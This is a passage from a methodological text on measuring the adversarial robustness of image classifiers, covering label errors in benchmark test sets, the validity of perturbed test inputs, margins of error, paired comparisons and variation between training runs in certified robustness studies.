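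Even when the denominator is clear, the conversion can also fail if it is applied to averages over several networks. If one network has 90% clean accuracy and a 10% attack success rate, and another has 50% for both, their robust accuracies are 81% and 25%, which average 53%. Multiplying the average clean accuracy by one minus the average attack success rate gives 49%. A similar error occurs when a paper measures clean accuracy on the full test set and robust accuracy on a small sample, since the network may be more accurate on one than the other.

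Even the counts of all five outcomes are not always enough, because many systems act on a prediction only if the network's confidence reaches a threshold. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the threshold is 0.8, and a network labels two clean images correctly with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6. After perturbation, one prediction is right with a confidence of 0.6 and the other is wrong with a confidence of 0.8. This counts as one retained correct answer and one harmful flip, whichever image flipped. If the image that started at 0.9 stayed right, the system has stopped acting on a correct prediction for that image. If it flipped, the system has gone from acting on a correct prediction to acting on a wrong one. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs the clean and perturbed predictions for each image and their confidences.

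## Checking the labels of seeds and of perturbed inputs

Researchers need a correct label to decide whether a prediction is wrong, but the recorded label may be incorrect. One ImageNet photograph of a suspension bridge is labelled "pier", so the correct prediction "suspension bridge" counts as an error unless someone checks the label. A perturbed input can also be mislabelled, because it keeps the seed's label even if the perturbation has destroyed the object or turned it into something else.

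### Wrong labels in standard test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten public datasets. They used trained networks to flag examples whose labels looked doubtful, then showed flagged examples to five crowd workers each. The workers could choose the given label, the network's suggestion, both or neither. If fewer than three chose the given label, Northcutt and colleagues counted the label as an error. They found error rates of 0.15% for MNIST, 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 5.85% for CIFAR-100 and 5.83% for ImageNet.

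These rates are low estimates because the workers saw only flagged images. In a separate review of ImageNet, experts found errors in 41% of flagged images and 16% of unflagged ones. Since 89% of the images were unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues put the total closer to 20%. But more than half of the errors in unflagged images were in photographs that showed both the labelled object and another one. If only images without the labelled object count as errors, the total from the same review is about 9%.

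Later work supports a somewhat higher figure. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed no ImageNet class.

Relabelling does not settle every case. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared these annotations with ReaL, a relabelling from 2020. After excluding uncertain cases, Guo calculated an error rate of 11.1% from the new annotations and 15.7% from ReaL. The two agreed for only 86% of the images on whether the original label was right.

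### What removing wrong predictions does to mislabelled seeds

Excluding seeds that the network gets wrong before perturbation removes many mislabelled seeds, but it keeps those on which the network repeats the wrong label. Guo found that one ResNet-50 missed a quarter of the ImageNet images and that 28% of those had wrong labels. Scaled to 10,000 images, the figures are approximately:

| | Prediction matches the label (kept) | Prediction differs (removed) | All |
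|---|---|---|---|
| Label right | 7,090 | 1,800 | 8,890 |
| Label wrong | 410 | 700 | 1,110 |
| All | 7,500 | 2,500 | 10,000 |

The ResNet-50 was right on some of the 700 removed images with wrong labels. For about a third of the mislabelled images that contained any ImageNet class, the four supervised models that Volkov and colleagues tested named an object that was in the image. If the ResNet-50 was equally accurate, about 240 of its removed predictions were correct.

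The 410 mislabelled images that remain distort the results in the opposite direction. If the network predicts "pier" for the suspension bridge both before and after the attack, the study counts the prediction as correct and robust. If the attack changes the prediction to "suspension bridge", the study counts a harmful flip, although the new prediction is right. These images can add at most 4.1 points to robust accuracy measured on all 10,000 images, which matters only when the networks have similar scores.

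The distortion also affects comparisons between networks, because some networks repeat wrong labels more often than others. Northcutt and colleagues tested 34 networks on ImageNet images for which the workers had agreed on a label different from the original. NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. A filter based on the original labels would therefore keep more of these mislabelled seeds for NASNet than for ResNet-18.

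On the full ImageNet set, however, correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking. After the ambiguous images were removed, images with a clear corrected label made up only 2.9% of the test set, and ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 only if that share rose to about 9%. The models were ranked by clean accuracy, not robust accuracy.

### Why failures contain more label errors

Wrong labels are more common among images that networks fail on than in the pool as a whole. Guo expresses this as

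θ = π · c / f

where π is the share of wrong labels in the pool, f is the share of all images that the networks fail on, c is the share of mislabelled images that they fail on, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the failures. If networks fail on mislabelled images more often than on others, c is larger than f and the failures contain more label errors than the pool.

Wrong labels can be much more common among the images that classifiers get wrong. All 66 supervised classifiers in one of Guo's experiments failed on 1,892 images. Of those with a clear annotation, 61% were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. From these figures, this group contained about 21% of all mislabelled images but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the group were correctly labelled photographs of a single kind of object, the images that someone looking for hard seeds would want.

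Guo is the sole author of this preprint and has not yet released the data, but the expert review by Northcutt and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Label quality still varies among pools built from failures. In ImageNet-Hard, which consists of images that one model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops, Guo found no correct label for 32% of the images taken from ImageNet. For ImageNet-A, whose creators chose the final images by hand, one annotator could judge 140 images and found wrong labels on 10% of them, which is no higher than the rate in ImageNet.

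### When a perturbation changes the correct label

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked people to judge images from five test generators. They call an image valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task. A valid image may no longer match its original label, as when a generator turns a 5 into a clear 1.

Each generator produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, all meant to show the digit 5. For ImageNet, every generator except DeepJanus, which was not run on it, produced 20 misclassified images, all meant to show pizza. Two of 220 crowd workers judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella discarded images on which the two disagreed about validity. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of images judged valid, and the second is the share of valid images that kept their label.

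| Generator and what it changes | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore: lighting or patches of pixels | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DLFuzz: faint noise across the pixels | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| Sinvad: the code from which a generative model makes an image | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations: inner layers of a generative model | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
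| DeepJanus: the outline of the digit | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | – |

For Sinvad on SVHN, the two percentages multiply to about 8%, which is the share of reported failures that were real errors by the network. A count of failures would not have revealed this. DLFuzz preserved nearly all labels on MNIST and ImageNet, consistent with its developers' manual check, but on SVHN the workers judged that half of its valid images had lost their label.

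Some of the SVHN losses may come from the seeds. House numbers in SVHN are small and blurred, and the two workers agreed on validity for only 68% to 76% of the images. Riccio and Tonella describe no comparison with unperturbed seeds, so it is unclear how often workers would have misread the originals. The results cover just one class per dataset, and Sinvad's 60% on ImageNet is based on only ten images.

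### How well programs judge validity

Checking thousands of images by hand is slow, so Riccio and Tonella also tested two programs, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The network is trained on the same data as the classifier under test, so it should reconstruct unfamiliar images poorly. The program rejects an image as invalid if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. DAIV sets this threshold using a second dataset of images from outside the task, while SelfOracle uses the training data alone.

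Riccio and Tonella report that the programs agreed with people 78% of the time on average and call this a good match. However, most of the images were valid, so a program that accepted every image would have agreed with people about 88% of the time by the same averaging. Adding up their counts over all the generators and datasets shows how the programs handled valid and invalid images separately:

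| Program | Valid images accepted | Invalid images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DAIV | 603 of 819 (74%) | 40 of 95 (42%) |
| SelfOracle | 712 of 819 (87%) | 29 of 95 (31%) |

Even these rejections are weak evidence that the programs can tell valid images from invalid ones. All 29 invalid images that SelfOracle rejected came from DeepJanus on SVHN, where SelfOracle rejected 75 of 76 images, including all 46 valid ones. Neither program rejected any of the invalid images on MNIST or ImageNet.

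The two programs respond to low-level features more than to content. MNIST digits have a plain black background, so a little grey noise can make a readable digit look unfamiliar to the programs. ImageNet is so varied that the network learns to reconstruct almost any image, including meaningless mixtures of objects. Neither program checks whether a valid image has kept its label.

Invalid inputs can also put the wrong test generator at the top of a comparison. In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) compared four generators on ten separate sets of 100 correctly classified test images per dataset. On ImageNet, Sinvad caused a wrong prediction for 100% of the seeds, compared with 42.6% for DeepFault, 34% for DeepHunter and 32% for AdvGAN. But Sinvad had produced invalid inputs such as black images, for which any label is meaningless.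 The generative model that Mzoughi and colleagues had adapted for it could not handle ImageNet photographs.

Mzoughi and colleagues noticed the problem and scored naturalness with LPIPS, which uses a network's internal features to measure how different two images look. Sinvad's ImageNet outputs scored 0.94, far from their seeds, while the other tools' outputs scored between 0.22 and 0.44. LPIPS can help detect images that have changed drastically, but it cannot establish that a label still holds, because closing one gap in a handwritten 5 can make it a 6 while changing few pixels. Mzoughi and colleagues did not ask people to check the images, so we don't know how many of the other tools' failures were real.

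### Inspecting three samples

A study can measure these errors by having people inspect three random samples:

1. Seeds, drawn before anyone removes wrong predictions. The error rate is the share whose label is wrong.
2. Perturbed inputs, drawn from all those the study tested, whether or not the network failed on them. The error rate is the share that are unrecognizable or do not match the label they inherited.
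3. Reported failures. The error rate is the share in which the input or its label is at fault, so that the failure says nothing about the network.

The study should report the three rates separately because the errors they measure have different remedies. If 3% of seeds and 5% of perturbed inputs have errors, perturbation probably accounts for about two of the five percentage points. Tightening the perturbation limit may remove those two points, but removing the other three requires relabelling the seeds. Adding the rates would count some errors twice, because the perturbed versions of a mislabelled seed usually inherit its wrong label.

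Inspectors should not know which sample an image comes from or see the network's prediction, which might influence them. Mixing unaltered seeds with the perturbed inputs shows how often inspectors misread the originals. Inspectors also need an "unclear" option, and the study should report how often they use it. Guo's annotator marked 28% of the images as unclear.

Images with known labels can reveal the inspectors' own mistakes. If inspectors call a share u of correct labels wrong and a share v of wrong labels correct, then

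true error rate = (observed error rate − u) / (1 − u − v)

Guo's annotator marked no correct labels as wrong in these control images but missed 4 of the 14 wrong labels, or 29%. For the part of ImageNet-Hard that came from other datasets, correcting for these misses raises the estimated label error rate from 41% to 57%. With so few control images, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, so a study that relies on this formula needs many more control images.

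Checking labels by hand takes a manageable amount of time. Experts in the study by Northcutt and colleagues spent an average of 67 seconds on each image, so two people inspecting 200 images from each sample would need about 22 hours in total. AI systems are not yet a safe replacement for human checkers. Guo counted a label as wrong only when two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both rejected it. This method found 47% of the wrong labels in a random ImageNet sample, but only one of the 14 that the annotator had found in ImageNet-A.

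### Applying the three rates

The share of failures that come from faulty inputs, meaning inputs that are invalid or have a wrong label, does not apply to the whole test set, because failures are not a random sample of it. For example, if a study tests 10,000 perturbed inputs, one per seed, and the network fails on 20% of the sound inputs and 90% of the faulty ones, faulty inputs will make up a larger share of the failures than of the whole set.

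| | All perturbed inputs | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 9,500 | 1,900 |
| Faulty | 500 | 450 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,350 |
| Share faulty | 5% | 19% |

A researcher who inspected only the failures and applied the 19% to the whole set would estimate about 1,900 faulty inputs instead of 500. Applying the 5% to the failures would give an estimate of about 118 faulty inputs among them instead of 450.

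Correcting the failure rate requires both figures. If q is the reported failure rate, a the share of faulty inputs in the whole set and b the share among failures, then

corrected failure rate = q · (1 − b) / (1 − a)

Here the result is 23.5% × 0.81 / 0.95, or 20%, the true rate on sound inputs. If the researcher used 19% for both a and b, the two brackets would cancel and the result would stay at the reported 23.5%.

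The formula assumes that the study counts individual perturbed inputs. Some studies instead count a seed as failed if any of its mutants causes a wrong prediction, and the two counts can differ greatly. In Mzoughi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, DeepHunter found a failure for 72% of the seeds, although only 6% of its generated images caused one. To check a failed seed, an inspector has to look through its failing mutants until they find a sound one. If none is sound, the study has not shown that the network fails on that seed.

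Researchers who correct individual labels should also check the predictions that the study counted as right. On the part of ImageNet-Hard taken from ImageNet, Guo first accepted the newly found labels as well as the original ones, which raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. Guo then left out images with no ImageNet class and accepted only classes that the annotators had found in the image. On the remaining images, accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because 13% of the model's predictions originally counted as right had matched wrong labels.

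## Deciding how many inputs and how many trained models to test

A robustness figure varies by chance even when the seed inputs are sound and correctly labeled. A different sample of test images would give a slightly different percentage, and so would another network trained by the same program with a different random seed. Testing more images reduces the uncertainty from sampling but not the variation between trained networks, which a researcher can see only by training several.

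### The margin of error of a percentage

Suppose a researcher draws n seeds at random and scores each one 1 if the network withstands the attack and 0 if it fails. If the network withstands the attack on a share p of the whole pool, a single score has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides that variance by n, so the measured share has

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

In about 95% of samples, the measured share lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, a distance called the margin of error. If the true share is 50% and the sample has 100 inputs, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/100), or 9.8 percentage points.

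| Inputs tested | Margin near 50% | Margin near 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.9 points | 8.3 points |
| 100 | 9.8 points | 5.9 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 0.6 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many inputs. When the measured rate is near 50%, a margin of 5 points requires 385 inputs and one of 2 points requires 2,401. The formula assumes that every input in the pool had the same chance of selection. If the chances were unequal, the average should be weighted.

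The relevant n is the number of inputs in the denominator. If a study draws 1,000 seeds but calculates the attack success rate over the 750 that the network labels correctly before the attack, the margin of error for a rate near 50% is 3.6 points instead of the 3.1 points that 1,000 inputs would give.

The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a network withstands the attack on all 100 seeds, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is wrong. A better approach is to find the failure rate q at which 100 successes in a row would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − q)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a q of about 3%. In general, after n successes and no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

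A study that tests every image in its pool has no sampling error for that pool, but it does have sampling error if its claim extends to new images collected in the same way. For example, RobustBench's figure of 66.56% on CIFAR-10 is the exact share of test images still classified correctly under the attacks, but a new set of 10,000 similar images could easily give a result one percentage point higher or lower.

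### Sample sizes in use

Attacks on image classifiers are fast enough to run on fairly large samples. Ghamizi and colleagues list the robust accuracies of several RobustBench networks on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, although they used 1,000 in their own experiments. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) also used 1,000 images to compare attacks in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*. For attacks that limit the change to each pixel, they set the limit separately for each network so that the best attack left an accuracy of roughly 50%. This keeps the results away from 0% and from clean accuracy, where all attacks give similar results, but the margin of error is widest near 50%. On one CIFAR-10 network, their new attack left an accuracy of 57.0% and a standard attack 57.1%, a difference of one image. On an ImageNet network, the figures were 37.0% and 51.0%, a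 difference of 140 images.

Proofs take much longer. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition compares verifiers on benchmarks, or sets of problems. Each problem, or instance, combines a network, a property to prove and a time limit. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the time limits in one benchmark can total at most six hours, which allows 100 images 3.6 minutes each.

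Some benchmarks use far fewer images. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) describes one built from traffic signs for the 2023 competition. Its designers drew three random test images for each network and combined them with several perturbation sizes. With 480 seconds per instance, the six-hour cap allowed 45 instances. This is reasonable for comparing verifiers, because they are all run on the same problems. It would be a poor way to measure a network's robustness, because with three images the certified share at a given perturbation size can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Adding perturbation sizes does not make up for having so few images, because the results for one image are closely related. An image that is robust to a large perturbation limit is also robust to every smaller one.

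*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) criticizes the competition for a different reason. It reports that all the competitions up to then had sampled inputs uniformly at random, and objects that such a sample can miss the points where a network is not robust. This is a valid objection to the claim that a network is robust everywhere, because even if all 100 sampled inputs are certified robust, the failure rate could still be 3%. It does not apply to a claim about the share of inputs on which the network is robust, because a random sample can estimate that share.

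Cost also limits how many inputs studies of language models can test. Maloyan's thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), used 50 prompts for each combination of model, attack and task. It calculates a margin of error of 19 points using Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for scores between 0 and 1 whatever their distribution. Bootstrap resampling, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results, gives 12 to 14 points for average scores near 50%, in line with the table above. Pooling four tasks raises the sample to 200 prompts per model and reduces the margin to about 7 points.

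Le and Cao (2026) verified 100 inputs for each network in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. At five minutes per input, this could take more than eight hours for one network and one perturbation size, and verifying 10,000 inputs could take 35 days.

| Study | Inputs behind one percentage | Margin near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Maloyan, one task | 50 | 13.9 points |
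| Le and Cao | 100 | 9.8 points |
| Maloyan, four tasks together | 200 | 6.9 points |
| Croce, Rauber and Hein, MNIST networks | 500 | 4.4 points |
| Brendel and colleagues | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| RobustBench, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 1.0 point |

### Taking the first 100 test images

Le and Cao used the first 100 images in each test set instead of a random sample. Other researchers can easily repeat this choice, and it gives every network the same images. But the margin of 9.8 points applies to a random sample, and the first 100 images are equivalent to one only if the order of images in the file is unrelated to their difficulty.

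Several kinds of order would violate that assumption. If a file lists 10,000 images class by class, with 1,000 in each class, the first 100 all belong to the same class. If it lists them by source, the first 100 may all come from one camera, or even be pieces of one large photograph. The resulting error has no fixed limit, and testing the next 100 images may not reveal it, because they could come from the same class or source.

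A researcher can check whether the first 100 images in a test set are typical by comparing their class counts and clean accuracy with those of the whole set. If a network has 84% clean accuracy on the whole set, a random sample of 100 images would normally score between 77% and 91%. A score outside that range is a warning that the first 100 images may not be typical, though a score inside it does not prove that they are. Drawing the images at random avoids this problem, and publishing their positions in the file makes the test just as easy to repeat.

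### Comparing two networks on the same images

Networks A and B, from the example in the section on wrong predictions, withstand an attack on 570 and 520 of the same 1,000 images. Suppose the results for individual images are as follows:

| | B withstands | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A withstands | 480 | 90 |
| A fails | 40 | 390 |

The 870 images on which both networks succeed or both fail say nothing about which is better. If the two were equally robust, the other 130 should split about evenly. McNemar's test checks whether the actual split of 90 to 40 is too uneven for chance:

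(90 − 40)² / (90 + 40) = 19.2

Chance alone would produce a value this large about once in 90,000 comparisons of equally robust networks.

An unpaired test ignores which images the networks shared. It adds the variances of the two percentages and gives the difference a standard error of

√(0.57 × 0.43/1,000 + 0.52 × 0.48/1,000) = 2.2 points

The five-point lead is then 2.25 standard errors, a gap that chance would produce in about one in 40 comparisons. The paired calculation gives a smaller standard error, 1.1 points, because images that are hard for A are usually hard for B, and this shared difficulty cancels in the difference. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from 0.6 to 9.4 points with the unpaired method and from 2.8 to 7.2 with the paired one.

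The choice of test matters more with fewer images. With 200 images and the same proportions, the split would be 18 to 8. Under the unpaired test, a difference this large would have a 32% probability of arising by chance. Under an exact version of McNemar's test, which suits such small counts better, the probability would be about 8%. Neither result is strong evidence of a difference, but the paired result is much closer to it.

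The same reasoning applies to the number of images a comparison needs. Researchers often want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. For two independent samples with rates near 50%, Maloyan estimates that the smallest difference meeting this standard is about 28 points with 50 prompts per sample and about 14 points with 200. Detecting a five-point difference would require nearly 1,600 images for each network. If both networks are tested on the same images and disagree as often as A and B do, about 400 images are enough to detect that difference.

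McNemar's test requires each network's result on every image, so a reader cannot apply it to two published percentages. A study that compares many networks should also allow for the number of tests. Twenty networks form 190 pairs, and if the networks were all equally robust, about nine or ten pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level. Maloyan applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests.

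### Mutants of one seed

Mutants of one seed tend to fail together, so each further mutant adds less information than a new photograph would. If a test generator turns 200 seeds into 4,000 mutants, using 4,000 as n overstates the effective sample size.

Let each of k seeds have m mutants, and let ρ be the correlation between the results for two mutants of the same seed. The variance of the overall failure rate is then

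p(1 − p)/(k·m) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The bracket shows how many times larger the variance is than it would be with independent tests. Dividing the number of mutants by it gives the equivalent number of independent tests:

k·m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Suppose a study uses 200 seeds with 20 mutants each, and results for mutants of the same seed have a correlation of 0.5. Dividing the 4,000 mutants by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.5 = 10.5 shows that they give about as much information as 380 independent tests. For a rate near 50%, the margin of error is 5.0 percentage points. A researcher who treated the mutants as independent would report 1.5 points.

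| Seeds | Mutants per seed | Correlation | Equivalent independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 0 | 4,000 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.1 | 1,379 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.5 | 381 |
| 200 | 20 | 1 | 200 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 400 |
| 400 | 10 | 0.5 | 727 |

If results for mutants of the same seed have a correlation of 0.5, 200 seeds are equivalent to at most 400 independent tests, however many mutants each seed has. Making 1,000 mutants of each seed instead of 20 hardly helps. Using 400 seeds with 10 mutants each keeps the total at 4,000 mutants but is equivalent to almost twice as many independent tests as using 200 seeds with 20 each.

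Researchers can estimate the standard error without knowing the correlation in advance, by calculating the failure rate for each seed and using the variation between those 200 rates. They can also use the bootstrap, as long as they resample whole seeds with all their mutants. Resampling individual mutants would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent. Both methods also work when some seeds have more mutants than others.

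### Variation between training runs

Testing one network on more images gives a more precise measurement of that network, but a claim about a training method covers all the networks the method might produce. Clean accuracy usually varies little between random seeds. Le and Cao cite an earlier study in which the accuracy of 50 ImageNet networks had a standard deviation of 0.1 points.

Le and Cao measured this variation for certified robustness. They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST and another ten to detect frost in photographs of Mars. They stopped training each network when it reached 99.4% accuracy on the MNIST test set or 84% on the Mars test set. They then checked whether perturbations within a given limit could change each network's predictions, using α,β-CROWN, the verifier that has won the verification competition every year since 2021.

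The last column gives the correlation between the networks' results on the first 50 images and their results on the next 50, to check whether a network that did well on some images would also do well on others.

| Images | Limit per pixel | Average certified | Standard deviation between networks | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
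| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

The ten MNIST networks had almost identical clean accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points, but their certified shares differed by as much as 83 points. The choice of images cannot explain this difference, because every network was tested on the same 100. The standard deviation of the certified shares was 28.9 points. Ten networks give only a rough estimate of it, but even the lower end of a conventional 95% interval is about 20 points. For these networks, the certified share from one training run is a very poor predictor of the share from the next.

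### How far the MNIST result carries over

Clean accuracy varied much less than the certified shares partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network at the same test accuracy. The networks may also have trained for different lengths of time as a result, which could itself affect their robustness. The certified shares do vary between networks, but it is misleading to describe this variation as hundreds of times larger than the natural variation in accuracy.

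The perturbation sizes matter even more. When the limit rose from 0.006 to 0.008, the average certified share fell by 59 points, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001 in the perturbation that a network can withstand, about a seventh of the limit. This moderate difference between networks looks enormous because the limits lie where many images are close to the edge of what the verifier can certify. The standard deviation would be close to zero at a much smaller limit, where almost every image would be certified for every network, and at a much larger one, where almost none would.

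Some of the variation may also come from the verifier. Le and Cao counted the inputs it certified within five minutes, so a proof that needed six minutes would have counted as a failure. They do not say how many inputs timed out. Two equally robust networks could therefore have different counts if one is easier to verify. Running an attack on the same images would have given an upper bound on the number of robust inputs for each network and shown how much of the variation was in robustness.

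The networks were also trained with an ordinary method that does nothing to make proofs easier. Le and Cao compare the variation with gains reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, most of which use training designed for it. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) includes a closer comparison. Its researchers used interval bound propagation, a training method that calculates a range for each unit's output and trains the network to give the right label throughout the resulting range. They trained ten networks of each type with different random seeds and certified them at a limit of 0.3:

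| Images and network type | Average certified | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 70.7% | 2.45 points | 65.0% and 74.0% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 86.1% | 0.56 points | 85.0% and 86.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 41.5% | 1.82 points | 38.8% and 45.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 51.3% | 0.86 points | 50.0% and 52.2% |

On MNIST, these standard deviations are between about 12 and 50 times smaller than Le and Cao's largest, but they are still large enough to affect a comparison. The main results list 74.0% for the fully connected MNIST network, which is the best of the ten runs because the researchers had tuned the training settings with that random seed. A competing method scored 70.5% in a single run. That is 3.5 points below the best run but only 0.2 points below the ten-run average of 70.7%, although the competitor's result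 may also have benefited from tuning. This variation is much too small to explain larger gaps in the same results, such as 74.0% against 57.0%.

Another family of methods, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input and certifies a distance within which the majority label cannot change. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) reports the average certified distance over five training runs for several methods. The standard deviations were all below 0.5% of the average on MNIST but reached 4% on CIFAR-10. An average distance is more stable than the share of images certified at one fixed distance, because an image whose certified distance drops from just above that limit to just below it barely changes the average. Even so, two of the CIFAR-10 methods averaged 0.541 and 0.525, with standard deviations of 0.011 and 0.021. If each method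 were trained only once, the one with the lower average would score higher about a quarter of the time.

Le and Cao found that the largest gains in the 11 papers ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and that none of the papers gave confidence intervals. They conclude that the gains are unconvincing because their own standard deviations are larger. This does not follow, because they measured those standard deviations on different networks from the ones in the 11 papers. Their statistical evidence from Mars is also selective. They claim that the standard deviation exceeds 8.5 points, the second-largest gain, based on the 11.8 points at the limit of 0.0009 (p = 0.046). That was the largest of six standard deviations, and the other five were between 4.9 and 6.3 points. Correcting for the choice among six would remove the statistical significance.

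A more modest version of their warning is well founded. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2.45 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 2.45, or 3.5 points, and a margin of error of 6.8 points. Many of the published gains are smaller than that. If the standard deviation is 0.56 points, the margin is only 1.6 points, and even a gain of 2.04 points would exceed it. Without repeated runs, a reader cannot know which standard deviation applies.

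### Whether a lucky network stays lucky

Le and Cao object to dealing with variation between runs by training, say, ten networks and keeping the most robust. They argue that this treats the random seed as a setting to tune and that the chosen network may not keep its lead on new images. They point to the weak correlation between halves in some of the Mars results.

Fifty images are too few to show this. The Mars networks were fairly similar, so the chance that particular images suited particular networks could easily change their order. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how the reliability of a test improves with its length, gives the expected correlation when each half has c times as many images:

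c·r / [1 + (c − 1)·r]

With a correlation r of 0.31 for 50 images, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts about 0.90 for 1,000. The 0.31 is very uncertain, because with ten networks it is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from −0.40 to 0.79. On MNIST, the networks differed so much that 50 images were enough to rank them reliably.

A developer can reasonably train ten networks and keep the most robust one for use, provided they measure its robustness again on images they did not use to choose it. The result is evidence that the training method is better than another only if the other method's network was also the best of ten.

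### Whether repeated runs are worthwhile

Ghamizi and colleagues take nearly the opposite position on repetition. They argue that repeating the whole experiment is "unfruitful" because training already repeats over many batches of data and many passes. The standard deviation across their own five runs was below 1%.

The argument about batches is weak. Training on many batches averages out the influence of any one batch, but each training run still follows one path from one starting point, and another path can produce a different network. Le and Cao's networks were also trained on many batches, and their certified shares still varied widely.

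The measurement by Ghamizi and colleagues is more persuasive but covers a narrower case, so their finding and Le and Cao's can both be correct. They only continued training existing networks, and repeating this last stage does not show how much the networks would vary if trained from scratch. They also measured accuracy under attack at a standard limit, whereas Le and Cao measured certificates in a range where the certified share falls steeply.

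Whether to repeat training depends on the claim. A manufacturer that will install one particular network needs to know only how robust that network is, not how robust nine others from the same program are. A paper that recommends a training method needs several networks, or a good reason to believe that they would hardly differ. Ghamizi and colleagues' five runs give good reason to believe this about continued training of the kind they studied, but little reason to believe it about training from scratch.

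### Combining images and training runs

Suppose a researcher trains K networks with the same method and tests all of them on the same n randomly drawn images. The average robust accuracy then has a variance of

T/K + I/n + R/(K·n)

T is the variance between networks in their true robust accuracy. I is the variance between images in how often networks trained this way withstand the attack on each image. R is the remaining variance, which arises, for example, when an image happens to suit one network and not another. For results scored 0 or 1, the three add up to p(1 − p).

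With one network, the formula becomes T + p(1 − p)/n, minus a small correction of T/n. The second term is the sampling variance of a percentage, which shrinks as n grows, while T stays the same however many images the researcher tests. Adding networks without adding images leaves I/n unchanged, because all the networks are tested on the same sample, which may happen to be easy or difficult.

In a hypothetical example, the average robust accuracy is 50% and the standard deviation between networks is 2 percentage points, so T is 0.0004. I is 0.15 and R is 0.0996.

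| Networks | Images | Total tests | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.0 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 7.6 points |

A researcher who has tested one network on 1,000 images gains more by adding nine networks than by adding 9,000 images. Testing 100 networks on 100 images is much worse, because most of the error then comes from the small sample of images. These calculations leave out the compute needed for training, which is often far more than an attack needs.

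The formula also changes what the comparison of A and B can support. McNemar's test gave strong evidence that A is more robust than B on images like those tested. But suppose each network is the only one its developers trained, and that both training methods have a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. The difference between the methods then has a standard error of

√(0.0004 + 0.0004 + 0.0113²) = 3.0 points

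where 0.0113 is the more precise value of the paired standard error of 1.1 points. A's lead of five points is now only about 1.6 standard errors, and chance would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. A is almost certainly the better network, but the evidence that its training method is better is weak. Five networks per method would reduce the standard error to at most 1.7 points, and a five-point lead would then be convincing.

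Researchers have to estimate T from the networks they train, and a few networks give a poor estimate. With five networks per method, they should use the t-distribution, which widens the interval to allow for this uncertainty. They should also subtract the image noise from the observed variation. In the Mars results at the limit of 0.0006, the correlation between halves implies that only about 47% of the observed variance would persist on new images. The observed standard deviation of 5.9 points would then correspond to a true standard deviation of about 4 points between networks. Publishing the result for every network and image lets readers make these calculations and check whether one unusual training run accounts for most of the variation.

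## Estimating robustness when only some inputs can be labelled

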